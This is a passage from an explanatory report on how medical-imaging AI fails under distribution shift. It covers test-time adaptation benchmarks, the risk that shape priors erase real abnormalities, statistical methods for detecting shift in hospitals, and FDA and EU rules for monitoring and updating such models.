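∂H/∂γ = (−0.210 × 2 + 0.025 × (−0.1)) / 2 = −0.211

∂H/∂β = (−0.210 + 0.025) / 2 = −0.093

With η = 2, a far bigger step than anyone would use in practice, γ rises to 1.42 and β to 0.19.

| Voxel | Correct label | Bladder probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
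| A | Not bladder | 88% | 95% |
| B | Not bladder | 48% | 51% |

The update lowered the average entropy from 0.53 to 0.44, as intended. But the network is now more confident in its wrong label for A, and it now also labels B as bladder, because the two voxels share the same γ and β.

Something similar happened in one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, when they adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The share of digits it misread rose from 71.3% before adaptation to 79.8% afterwards. A network's confidence is not a reliable sign of the right answer when most of its predictions are wrong.

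### Why one patient at a time causes drift

Wang and colleagues point out that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the label that is already most likely. They avoided this by adapting to many predictions at once. In their main experiments, they used shuffled images in batches of 64 or 128, so each update had to suit a varied set of images.

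Hospitals often process one patient at a time. A scan contains millions of voxels, but they all come from one body, so the model can make the same mistake on thousands of them. The new μ and σ are also calculated from that body alone. If fluid fills much of the abdomen, it shifts the average for the whole scan, and normalisation subtracts part of the signal that makes this patient unusual.

A second problem is that changes to β can accumulate when successive patients are similar. Suppose each patient shifts β by 0.005. If the direction is random, a hundred patients typically shift it by about 0.05, since most of the steps cancel. But if all hundred have the same condition and the network makes the same mistake on each, β shifts by 0.5. The network then processes the next patient with ordinary anatomy using a β that has drifted from its trained value. Rehearsal, which protected accuracy on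 adults when developers retrained models on children, can't help here because the original scans aren't available.

Later methods try to limit the damage. EATA, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), updates the model only on samples whose entropy is below a threshold. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains that adapting to uncertain samples can hurt performance. But this filter lets through confident mistakes like the one about voxel A. CoTTA averages the model's weights over time and occasionally restores some of the original ones. A hospital could also reset the model after every patient, which would stop errors from building up across patients but would not prevent a bad update within a single scan.

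### Results on seven types of image

The table gives mean Dice scores from MedSeg-TTA. The first column of scores shows the U-Net's results on held-out images from its source dataset. The last column shows how many of the twenty methods did worse than no adaptation.

| Task | Source images | No adaptation | TENT | SFDA-FSM | Best method | Methods that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.667 (DL-TTA) | 2 |
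| Liver, CT | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.778 | 0.850 (DG-TTA) | 0 |
| Retina, photographs | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.932 (SFDA-FSM) | 4 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 0.833 (SFDA-FSM) | 1 |
| Bowel cancer, tissue slides | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 0.871 (SFDA-FSM) | 14 |
| Melanoma, skin images | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 0.926 (SFDA-FSM) | 11 |
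| Lungs, chest X-ray | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 0.966 (SFDA-FSM) | 2 |

Adaptation usually helped, but it lowered the Dice score in 34 of the 140 combinations of method and task. Tissue slides and skin images accounted for 25 of these failures. Only three methods never lowered the score: SFDA-FSM and AIF-SFDA, which change the input, and ProSFDA, which uses prior knowledge.

SFDA-FSM came closest to being the best method overall, with the highest Dice score on five tasks and an average gain of 0.105. However, nearly half of its total gain came from ultrasound, and it ranked only 15th on brain tumours. When scores were averaged by family, methods that change the input did best on five tasks, output regularisation did best on the liver, and prior knowledge did best on thyroid nodules by a margin of 0.002.

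A higher Dice score did not always mean a better outline. On the liver, TENT raised the Dice score by 0.03 but increased the 95% Hausdorff distance by two thirds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the boundary can shift during adaptation when a method does not constrain shape.

A hospital should also expect worse results than those in the "best method" column. The researchers used labels for the target images to identify the best method for each task, but a hospital using test-time adaptation has no such labels. It therefore can't identify the best method or tune the step size, and Yu and colleagues say the results are highly sensitive to step size.

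The starting network matters even more. In *VISTA*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on brain tumours in what appear to be the same 60 African patients. Their network scored 78.4% before any adaptation, against 59.5% for the one in MedSeg-TTA. This 19-point difference is much larger than the 7-point gain from the best of the twenty methods. The two teams trained on different scans, and Yu and colleagues concede that their plain U-Net is weak on this task.

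With the stronger network, TENT lowered the score slightly, to 77.8%. SmaRT, which several of the MedSeg-TTA researchers had helped develop, came second on this task in their benchmark but lowered the score to 72.2% in Deng and colleagues' test. VISTA, the new method, raised the score to 80.3%. Some of the large gains in MedSeg-TTA may therefore have come from fixing errors that a better-trained model would not have made.

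### Leaving the model unchanged

A study from September 2026 suggests trying something simpler first. Huang (2026), in *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, trained a network on heart MRI from Siemens scanners, then applied it to scans from Philips, GE and Canon machines, in that order. Instead of updating the network, Huang showed it 28 versions of each image, made from seven sizes (0.7 to 1.3 times the original) and four combinations of flips. The program reverses each transformation g on the resulting prediction and averages the probabilities:

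p̄(x) = (1/28) · Σ g⁻¹[p(g(x))]

Errors that differ between views partly cancel out. The table gives Dice scores in per cent. The average is over three heart structures, so it does not equal the mean of the scores for the three makes.

| Method | Philips | GE | Canon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, 28 views | 80.25 | 75.84 | 73.95 | 77.86 |
| Unchanged model, one view | 79.14 | 75.05 | 72.74 | 76.80 |
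| TENT | 73.18 | 74.24 | 76.07 | 74.06 |
| CoTTA | 78.78 | 71.60 | 64.04 | 73.88 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 67.61 | 67.71 | 66.75 | 67.44 |

Averaging the views gained 1.06 points. EATA and a related method called SAR scored about the same as TENT, so all five updating methods did worse on average than the unchanged model.

Huang blames a feedback loop in which uncertain predictions change the model, and the changed model makes the next predictions it learns from. CoTTA's results fit this explanation: on one view, it scored 0.4 points below the unchanged model on the first make of scanner, 3.5 below on the second and 8.7 below on the third. TENT showed the opposite pattern, starting 6.0 points behind and finishing 3.3 ahead. Huang tested only one order of scanners, so it is impossible to tell whether the order or the make of scanner produced either trend.

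The evidence is preliminary. Huang calls the paper a research draft and gives no confidence intervals, repeated runs or settings for the competing methods, so a badly chosen step size could explain some of those methods' losses. A second set of experiments in the same paper gives 78.16% for the same 28 views, a discrepancy of 0.30 points, which is not trivial next to a gain of 1.06. Processing 28 views also takes 28 times as much computing, and an unchanged model can't learn anything new about the target patients. But the method can't drift, which makes it a sensible minimum standard for more complicated methods, though MedSeg-TTA did not hold its twenty methods to it.

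### Correcting appearance or anatomy

To show that a method corrects for anatomy, researchers would have to vary the patients while keeping the scanner and labelling rules the same. No pair of datasets in MedSeg-TTA does this, and most mix scanner and population differences. The source lung X-rays come from a hospital in China and the target X-rays from a health department in the United States, with different machines. The skin images differ in camera, lighting, skin tone and lesion type. The retinal, liver and brain pairs also mix the two kinds of difference, and the source brain scans apparently come from patients who had already been treated. For thyroid nodules and tissue slides, Yu and colleagues mainly describe differences in equipment or preparation.

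The way the methods work suggests that they correct differences in appearance rather than anatomy. SFDA-FSM, the most successful one, leaves the image's phases unchanged, so it can hardly alter the shape or position of an organ. TENT scales and shifts each channel uniformly across the scan. This can make a network more sensitive to a feature it already detects, such as a faint edge, but it doesn't teach the network what a child's pancreas looks like.

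Newborns provide a more extreme test. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of MRI Skull-stripping Trained on Adult Data to Newborns*, Omidi, Mohammadshahi and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net on adult MRI scans to do skull-stripping, which separates the brain from the rest of the head. Its Dice score on newborns was just 0.079. Newborn brains differ from adult brains in size and shape, and their scans have the reversed contrast between grey and white matter mentioned earlier. The team tried inverting the contrast inside the brain on copies of the adult training scans, replacing each brightness C with C_max − C. They also tried DANN's feature alignment, using unlabelled newborn scans.

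| Training | Dice score on newborns |
|---|---|
| Adults only | 0.079 |
| With inverted contrast | 0.386 |
| With feature alignment | 0.609 |
| With both | 0.916 |

Inverting the contrast raised the score by 0.31, both on its own and when added to feature alignment, even though it changes no shapes. A good part of the apparent difference in anatomy was therefore a difference in appearance. Yu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that changing the input is not enough when shapes differ greatly. They may be right, but feature alignment could also have compensated for the newborns' weaker contrast, blur from movement, or the scanner. The experiment can't separate these effects, and it tested only five newborns. Omidi and colleagues also adapted their network during training, with access to the adult scans, so their success does not show that a hospital could do the same with a finished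 model.

Results are much weaker when the network adapts during use. Deng and colleagues also applied their adult-trained network to 261 children with brain tumours. Its Dice score was 39.2% without adaptation and 42.0% with VISTA, the best method they tested. The standard deviations of these scores over three runs were 1.8 and 1.1 points, so this small gain is uncertain. Children's brain tumours differ in kind from adults', and the network cannot learn from the unlabelled scans where such a tumour ends.

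Adaptation may recover little of the accuracy lost in a severe failure. In *Test-time Adaptation of Pelvic Bone Segmentation Models via Dynamic Reliability-Guided*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CT scans from an orthopaedic hospital and tested it on 44 scans from a kidney tumour collection. Without adaptation, its Dice score was 19.7%. Five existing methods, including TENT, raised the score to between 23.4% and 24.9%, and the team's own method raised it to 32.1%. A network trained on labelled scans from the target collection scored 97.8%, so the new method closed only 16% of the gap. It also worsened the 95% Hausdorff distance from 113 to 160 mm. On a second collection, it beat TENT by 0.6 points.

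Patients' anatomy probably did not cause most of this failure. Adult hip bones look fairly similar from one hospital to the next, and CT is the most standardised of the common scan types. Several of the older methods confused left with right, so the collections may store their scans in different orientations or cover different parts of the body. Developers should rule out such causes before they try to adapt a model.

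TENT also cannot detect when a network confuses left with right, because entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which label each belongs to. If a network gives the left hip a 95% probability of being the right hip, the entropy is the same as if it had given 95% to the correct label. Minimising entropy will therefore tend to increase the probability of the wrong label.

### How a shape prior can erase an abnormality

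Knowledge of anatomy could prevent some of these errors, since a plausible pelvis has one hip on each side. A shape prior is a rule or model that favours plausible outlines. *Post-DAE* (2020) describes one common type, a denoising autoencoder. This network needs only correct outlines to learn how to turn a damaged outline into a plausible one. It can then clean up the output of any segmentation network.

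Shape priors can also help correct appearance. In *Test-Time Adaptable Neural Networks for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2020), a small network adjusts the image before segmentation, and an autoencoder checks whether the resulting outline is plausible. The program repeats this for each patient until the outline improves. The method is meant for new scanners and protocols, where the usual range of shapes should still apply.

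That assumption becomes risky when the patients change. *Plug-and-play Shape Refinement Framework for Multi-site and Lifespan Brain Skull Stripping* (Li, Dan and colleagues, 2022) builds a dictionary of brain shapes from adults aged 21 to 45. For each new scan, the method finds the dictionary shape closest to the first segmentation, and a second network uses that shape to refine the outline. On older adults, this raised the Dice score from 88.3% to 91.6% and reduced the average distance between the outlines from 11.6 to 4.6 mm, partly by removing pieces of shoulder that the first network had labelled as brain.

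Li and colleagues also applied the method to newborns, assuming that brain shape does not vary with age, although the earlier work on infants contradicts this. They had no expert outlines for these scans, so they could judge the results only by eye. The refined outlines looked smooth and reasonable, but a program that draws on adult shapes will produce reasonable-looking outlines whether or not they match the newborn's brain.

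Disease is a more serious problem, because a prior can outweigh what is visible in a scan. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an abnormality in the training outlines by the strength of the evidence in the scan, as in the chest X-ray example.

Suppose a patient has a cavity in the liver where doctors destroyed a tumour, and the scan is 50 times as likely with a cavity as without one. If only one in 1,000 training outlines contains a cavity, the odds are 50/999, or about 20 to 1 against a cavity, so the program fills it in. In a clinic where half the patients have had this treatment, the same scan should give odds of 50 to 1 in favour. If no training outline contains a cavity, the prior odds are zero, and even a very clear scan can't change the result.

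The training procedure can make this worse. Li and colleagues trained their second network to repair correct outlines that they had corrupted by adding random false patches and removing random pieces. A network trained this way can fail to distinguish a real cavity from the artificial holes it learned to fill.

Small abnormalities may be the most likely to be removed by a prior based on healthy brains. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (2026) speculates that such a prior may preserve a large cavity left by a stroke, because it resembles one of the brain's normal fluid-filled spaces, but may replace a tiny lesion with the surrounding tissue, because healthy brains have no similar structure of that size. *A survey on shape-constraint deep learning for medical image segmentation* (2021) had already described the difficulty with unusual shapes, giving congenital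 heart disease as an example, and found no clear way to solve it.

Even a weak prior can make predictions less accurate. Huang adjusted the heart predictions to match the proportions of each structure in the training data. This lowered the average Dice score by 1.25 points and the heart muscle score by 4.4, although it improved results on Canon scans.

Yu and colleagues recommend reducing a prior's influence when it conflicts with the scan and recording each conflict. The program would still have to distinguish conflicts caused by disease from those caused by poor segmentation, which it can't do reliably without labels. A hospital could instead keep the outlines made with and without the prior and ask a clinician to check wherever they differ greatly.

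## Detecting shift in hospitals and the rules for updating models

The most direct way to detect distribution shift in a hospital is to compare the model's answers with the true ones, but in routine care the true answers often arrive late or never. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out that a diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after the scan, and that paying experts to label new images can cost too much. Software can extract labels from doctors' notes, but a change in the patients may also change how doctors write about them, which makes those labels less reliable.

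A reference test done later may also no longer reflect the patient's condition at the time of the original scan. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses X-ray video of the coronary arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. In a study of 207 patients, researchers compared its estimates with ultrasound scans made within seven days. The estimates agreed less well with the ultrasound when it came more than two days later. The patients' hearts may have changed in the meantime, so some of the apparent errors may not be real.

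Clinicians' ratings are available sooner but are a poor measure of accuracy. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians approved 78% of the outputs they rated, but they rated only 15% of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating the approval rate as a measure of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases.

Readers' agreement with the software can also change while the software stays the same. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each of two British hospital groups to accept or reject the findings of commercial chest X-ray software over ten sessions. At one group, acceptance rose from an estimated 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully.

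If software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, even this comparison is no longer possible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could re-read a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. If 1% of the X-rays that the software reports as normal contain a missed abnormality, re-reading 300 of them would reveal about three misses. If the error rate doubled, re-reading 300 would reveal about six, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve even at the old rate.

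### Signals that need no labels

Even without labels, a hospital can look for changes in the model's input images, its outputs, and its uncertainty about individual patients.

A program monitors inputs by comparing the features a network computes from recent images with those from the images used to validate the model.

Output monitoring needs only the model's answers. For each finding, Luis and colleagues first estimated how often the software would normally report it in patients of a given age and sex. They then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled. If the normal probability is p, each report of the finding adds log(2/(1 + p)), and each X-ray without one subtracts log(1 + p). For p = 10%, a report adds 0.60 and an X-ray without one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while nothing has changed and to rise if the odds have doubled. The monitoring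 program raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

In a simulation by Luis and colleagues using past X-rays from one hospital group, four findings triggered alarms across two commercial products. This count includes alarms from similar charts for detecting halved odds. They tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

The third signal concerns one patient at a time. The uncertainty method tested on infants' heart scans is an example, although a model can also be confidently wrong. Luis and colleagues instead measured how unusual each image was:

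T² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z holds the image's features, μ is their average over all images, and S describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. The program flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. That number has little meaning because the team used the same images to set the threshold, with a method that would always flag slightly under a tenth of them.

Of 66 flagged images whose problems the study lists, 43 showed poor positioning and 16 showed implants or other devices. Implants are part of the patient, so the same signal can flag both badly taken images and unusual bodies.

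### A two-sample test step by step

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, obtained their best results with a version that trains a second network to tell the batches apart:

1. Collect one batch of validation images and one of recent images, and split each into a training part and a test part.
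2. Train a network to recognise which batch an image came from. This requires no diagnoses.
3. Run the network on the test parts. If it gives validation images xᵢ higher scores f than recent images yⱼ, the average scores will differ. With m images in each test part, the difference is t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ).
4. Mix the test images, deal them at random into two new batches and calculate t again. Repeat this, for example, 999 times.
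5. Count the shuffles, b, that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 999). If it is below 0.05, raise an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the network has no real difference to learn, so t should be close to zero. With a 5% threshold, a hospital that ran an independent test every week would still have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

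Because t compares averages, it can miss a rare type of patient. Suppose the network's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a batch of 500 recent scans includes five children whose scores lie 3 standard deviations from the adults'. The children move the average by only 5/500 × 3 = 0.03. Chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of √(2/500), or about 0.06, so the test raises an alarm only if the difference reaches about 0.12. If one patient in 100 is a child, each batch would need about 8,500 images for a difference of 0.03 to reach the threshold, so the model would process about 85 children before the alarm.

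Checks on single images, by contrast, can miss a change in the mix of patients. Koch and colleagues explain that a model validated on a mixed population may end up being used mostly on one group within it. Each image then looks familiar, and the change is detectable only across a batch. A hospital therefore needs to check both single images and batches.

### X-rays during COVID-19 and retinal photographs

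Kore and colleagues studied detection of a real shift, the emergence of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model classified X-rays for 14 findings, and its average AUC hardly changed during the first wave. However, a two-sample test on image features and model outputs together detected the start and end of the wave, with some delay.

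The stable AUC does not prove that the model coped well with the new disease, because an average over 14 findings can barely move even when results for a few of them change. When the team simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more likely to reveal the shift.

Other simulations showed how much data the test requires. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. The test was also better at detecting extra inpatients than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were more common, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference between age groups. An increase in the share of men had to reach 40% to be detected with 4,000 images, and the test never detected it with 500. A small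 clinic might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

Koch and colleagues studied 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it correctly identified, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from only 261 images. A change in a clinic's mix of patients could therefore affect how well the model performs. They simulated such changes by filling the recent batch with a single type of patient or image. The table shows how the classifier-based test performed with 500 test images per batch.

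| Recent batch contains only | Training images per batch | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 100% |
| Patients of African or Asian descent | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, the majority group | 2,000 | Close to 100% |
| Women | 30,000 | 79% |

These shifts are extreme because the whole batch changes at once. When the team instead only increased the proportion of lower-quality images, detection rates fell. A clinic whose population changes gradually will probably need more images to detect the shift than the table shows.

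### Identifying the cause

An alarm is more useful if it shows what to do next. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If the images have changed, that adjustment can make the model worse.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating these cases. Suppose the model's outputs suggest that pneumonia has risen from 10% to 20% of patients. The method draws a new reference batch from the old images so that 20% of the batch shows pneumonia, then compares its features with those of the recent images. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and the method compares the model's outputs for the two batches. If the outputs differed before the adjustment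 but no longer do, the method classifies the shift as a change in both prevalence and image characteristics.

The team tested this method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 recent images and 95% of the time with 1,000. It correctly identified mixed shifts 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

Detecting shift requires image features as well as the model's outputs. When the share of women in chest X-ray datasets changed, a test on a pneumonia model's outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts. Tests on features from networks trained without labels detected 85% on average with only 250 recent images. Koch and colleagues needed far more data to detect a change in the sex ratio of patients from retinal photographs, probably because sex differences are obvious in chest X-rays but not in retinal photographs.

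The method can't distinguish population shift from acquisition shift, which is an important gap for the problems in the earlier sections. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information such as age and sex, but this reveals changes only in characteristics that the hospital records. A missing kidney, for example, may appear only in the surgical notes.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) tries to divide a loss of accuracy between its causes using Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Suppose a new scanner alone lowers the Dice score by 4 points, a new annotator alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 14. The scanner lowers the score by 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its share of the loss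 is 6 points. The annotator's share is 8, the average of 6 and 10.

The team applied this to nnU-Nets that outline brain lesions in multiple sclerosis, using scans of 53 patients from four centres with outlines by seven annotators. In tests on a different annotator's outlines, annotation accounted for 7.4% of Dice on average and image acquisition for 1.6%. In tests on another centre's scans, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. These shares varied widely, with standard deviations mostly larger than the averages.

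Gordaliza and colleagues did not measure population shift separately. If the patients at one centre had different brains or lesions, their images would differ too, and the method would probably attribute that difference to acquisition. The method also needs outlines from the new hospital to estimate how annotation has changed, so it can help explain a known failure but can't be used to detect new ones where labels are missing.

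### Images and outlines together

Segmentation offers another signal, because an outline should fit the image it came from. Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MID*, turn each image and each organ outline into features, join the two lists, and compare a batch of predictions with a reference batch of expert outlines. They approximate each batch by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculate

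MID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½)

where P is the reference batch, Q the new one, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The measure is zero if the two approximations are identical, and nobody has to outline the new scans.

Measured against a reference batch of CT scans, MID was 0.011 for held-out scans from the same collection, 0.278 for MRI of the same region, and 0.949 for heart MRI. The team also damaged expert outlines in five ways, using data from 13 collections. MID rose as the Dice score fell, with a rank correlation of −0.55. A similar measure that ignored the images had a correlation of −0.47, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so it is unclear whether including the images helps.

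MID could fail to detect some of the failures described earlier. It includes features only for organs that the network has marked, so an organ the network misses completely contributes nothing. The outlines are pooled, and their features describe shape and position but not labels, so MID stays the same if the network swaps the labels of the left and right kidneys. MID also correlated less strongly with Dice for false patches (−0.45) and missing slices (−0.42) than for outlines that were too large or too small. Unfamiliar images can also produce a high MID even when the outlines are good, as the team found with heart MRI.

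### Alarms without harm

A statistically clear shift may leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this by altering the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers. The last layer of such a network calculates its outputs from the features h as Wh + b. If the team adds a change δ for which Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

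so the features change but the outputs do not. A two-sample test on features raised an alarm in all six of these experiments, and a test on outputs raised none.

The output test can also detect a change that the feature test misses. In two other networks, the team shifted the outputs by a fixed amount, which worsened the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). The output test raised an alarm at both of the larger settings, while the feature test did not raise one at any setting.

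Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, darkening or rotating them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. For the first two classifiers, changes in the outputs predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while changes in the features did no better than a simple average. However, a measure based on features best predicted losses in AUC. Both scores measure the classifiers' performance, not injury to patients, and none of the alterations changed a patient's anatomy.

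Among real patients in the retinal study, the model's sensitivity was 0.82 for those with other eye diseases and 0.58 for everyone else, while its specificity was 0.96 and 0.98, respectively. If patients with other eye diseases became more common, the test would correctly detect a shift, but the model would find a larger share of those who needed referral and raise more false alarms.

### What hospitals have found

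Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how staff at the Mayo Clinic monitor 17 imaging programs, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff use control charts, a technique from manufacturing. According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, these charts set statistical limits on normal variation to help reveal unexpected changes.

Weekly runs dropped to zero for two programs. One stopped receiving scans from the hospital's software after someone changed the text label on a type of MRI scan. The other, a prostate segmentation program, was cut off by a change in the computer systems. A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on scans from new CT machines because the images were too large or the slices too thin. When it crashed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround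 time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

The crashes are a clear case of acquisition shift. Cook and colleagues describe no problems caused by unusual anatomy, but such failures may not be rare. Counting runs and crashes can't reveal a network that marks a kidney where there is none, because the program finishes normally. For three segmentation programs, the clinic also keeps the outlines that staff have corrected, which are much closer to true answers and could reveal such errors.

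The Montreal results are similar. Between June and July 2026, three heart programs completed 515 of 607 jobs. The other 92 failed because the study lacked the type of images the program needed. Among 140 negative ratings, clinicians cited a missed finding in 41 and a disagreement over a measurement in 33. Those categories could include patients unlike the training population, but the ratings alone aren't enough to identify them.

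Live monitoring has detected a shift in non-imaging data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, used to predict which patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a change in the recorded values of one blood test. The test apparently had too little weight in the model to affect the predictions much, so this shift too was detected without clear harm.

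Monitoring also depends on record-keeping. Luis and colleagues lost two of their three kinds of monitoring data from one hospital group because the platform deleted the raw records after 30 days. Some team members work for the company that makes the platform. Their test used past X-rays, so it shows that the system can run on a hospital's computers but not that it protects patients.

### Approval for future changes

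In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, and a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain a network each year with more scans of under-represented patients, and release the new version only if accuracy does not fall for any group. Kadoury and colleagues argue that their platform's version records and preset update criteria are the kind of documentation such a plan requires.

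A plan of this kind permits an update but doesn't detect when one is needed. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect deterioration and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties.

The European Union already requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices throughout their lifetime. Koch and colleagues explain how its Medical Device Regulation would apply to a drop in performance or a detected shift. The manufacturer must investigate, update its assessment of benefits and risks, and correct the device if necessary. It must inform the authorities of any corrective action. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but the hospital holds the images that reveal a shift, so the two have to arrange access to them.

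The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that require assessment by an outside body. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

### A separate model for each patient

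These rules mostly assume that a manufacturer releases a version, tests it and then watches how it performs on many patients. The patient-specific networks for rectal tumours do not fit this assumption, because a hospital may use each one for only one day.

The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer's plan for changing a model to include changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients, if the manufacturer specifies them in advance. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. In principle, a manufacturer could therefore seek approval for the retraining procedure instead of for each network the procedure produces.

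A change plan normally includes tests that a new version must pass before release, but the hospital has no unseen scan to test these networks on. A manufacturer could validate the procedure on many past patients and add fixed checks, such as a limit on how far a new outline may differ from the last approved one. But a strict limit would also reject correct outlines on days when the tumour had changed shape most. It is therefore uncertain whether a regulator would accept these checks in place of a test of each network.

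Monitoring is easier here in one respect than for a chest X-ray model, because a clinician corrects the outlines at every session. A manufacturer could pool the corrections from many patients and check whether clinicians are editing more. This would still underestimate some failures, because clinicians in a hurry may accept small errors. Test-time adaptation fits the rules less well, because the model changes without any labelled answer to check the change against.

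### The limits of injury reports

If monitoring misses a failure, the first sign may be an injury report. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, shows how little such reports can establish. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during TruDi's first three years or so on the market. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured by November 2025.

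The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI made the device more dangerous. The counts don't include the number of operations, so wider use could explain some of the rise. Publicity can also encourage reporting, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The agency cautions that the reports often lack detail and can't by themselves establish blame.

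Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients have sued, claiming that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection, and Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. Nothing in the investigation shows that distribution shift caused the injuries. To test that, investigators would need the scans, the software's record of each operation, the instruments' true positions and a description of the patients in the training data.

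Another report, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report did not mention harm to any patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Distribution shift can cause this kind of error, but so can a software fault, a poor image or a model that was inaccurate from the start.

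Of 1,401 reports that Reuters linked to devices on the FDA's list of AI products, at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may involve faults unrelated to AI, and some AI errors may never have been reported. Investigating AI errors takes specialists. An FDA unit that checked, among other things, whether AI devices deteriorate over time lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, according to current and former employees.
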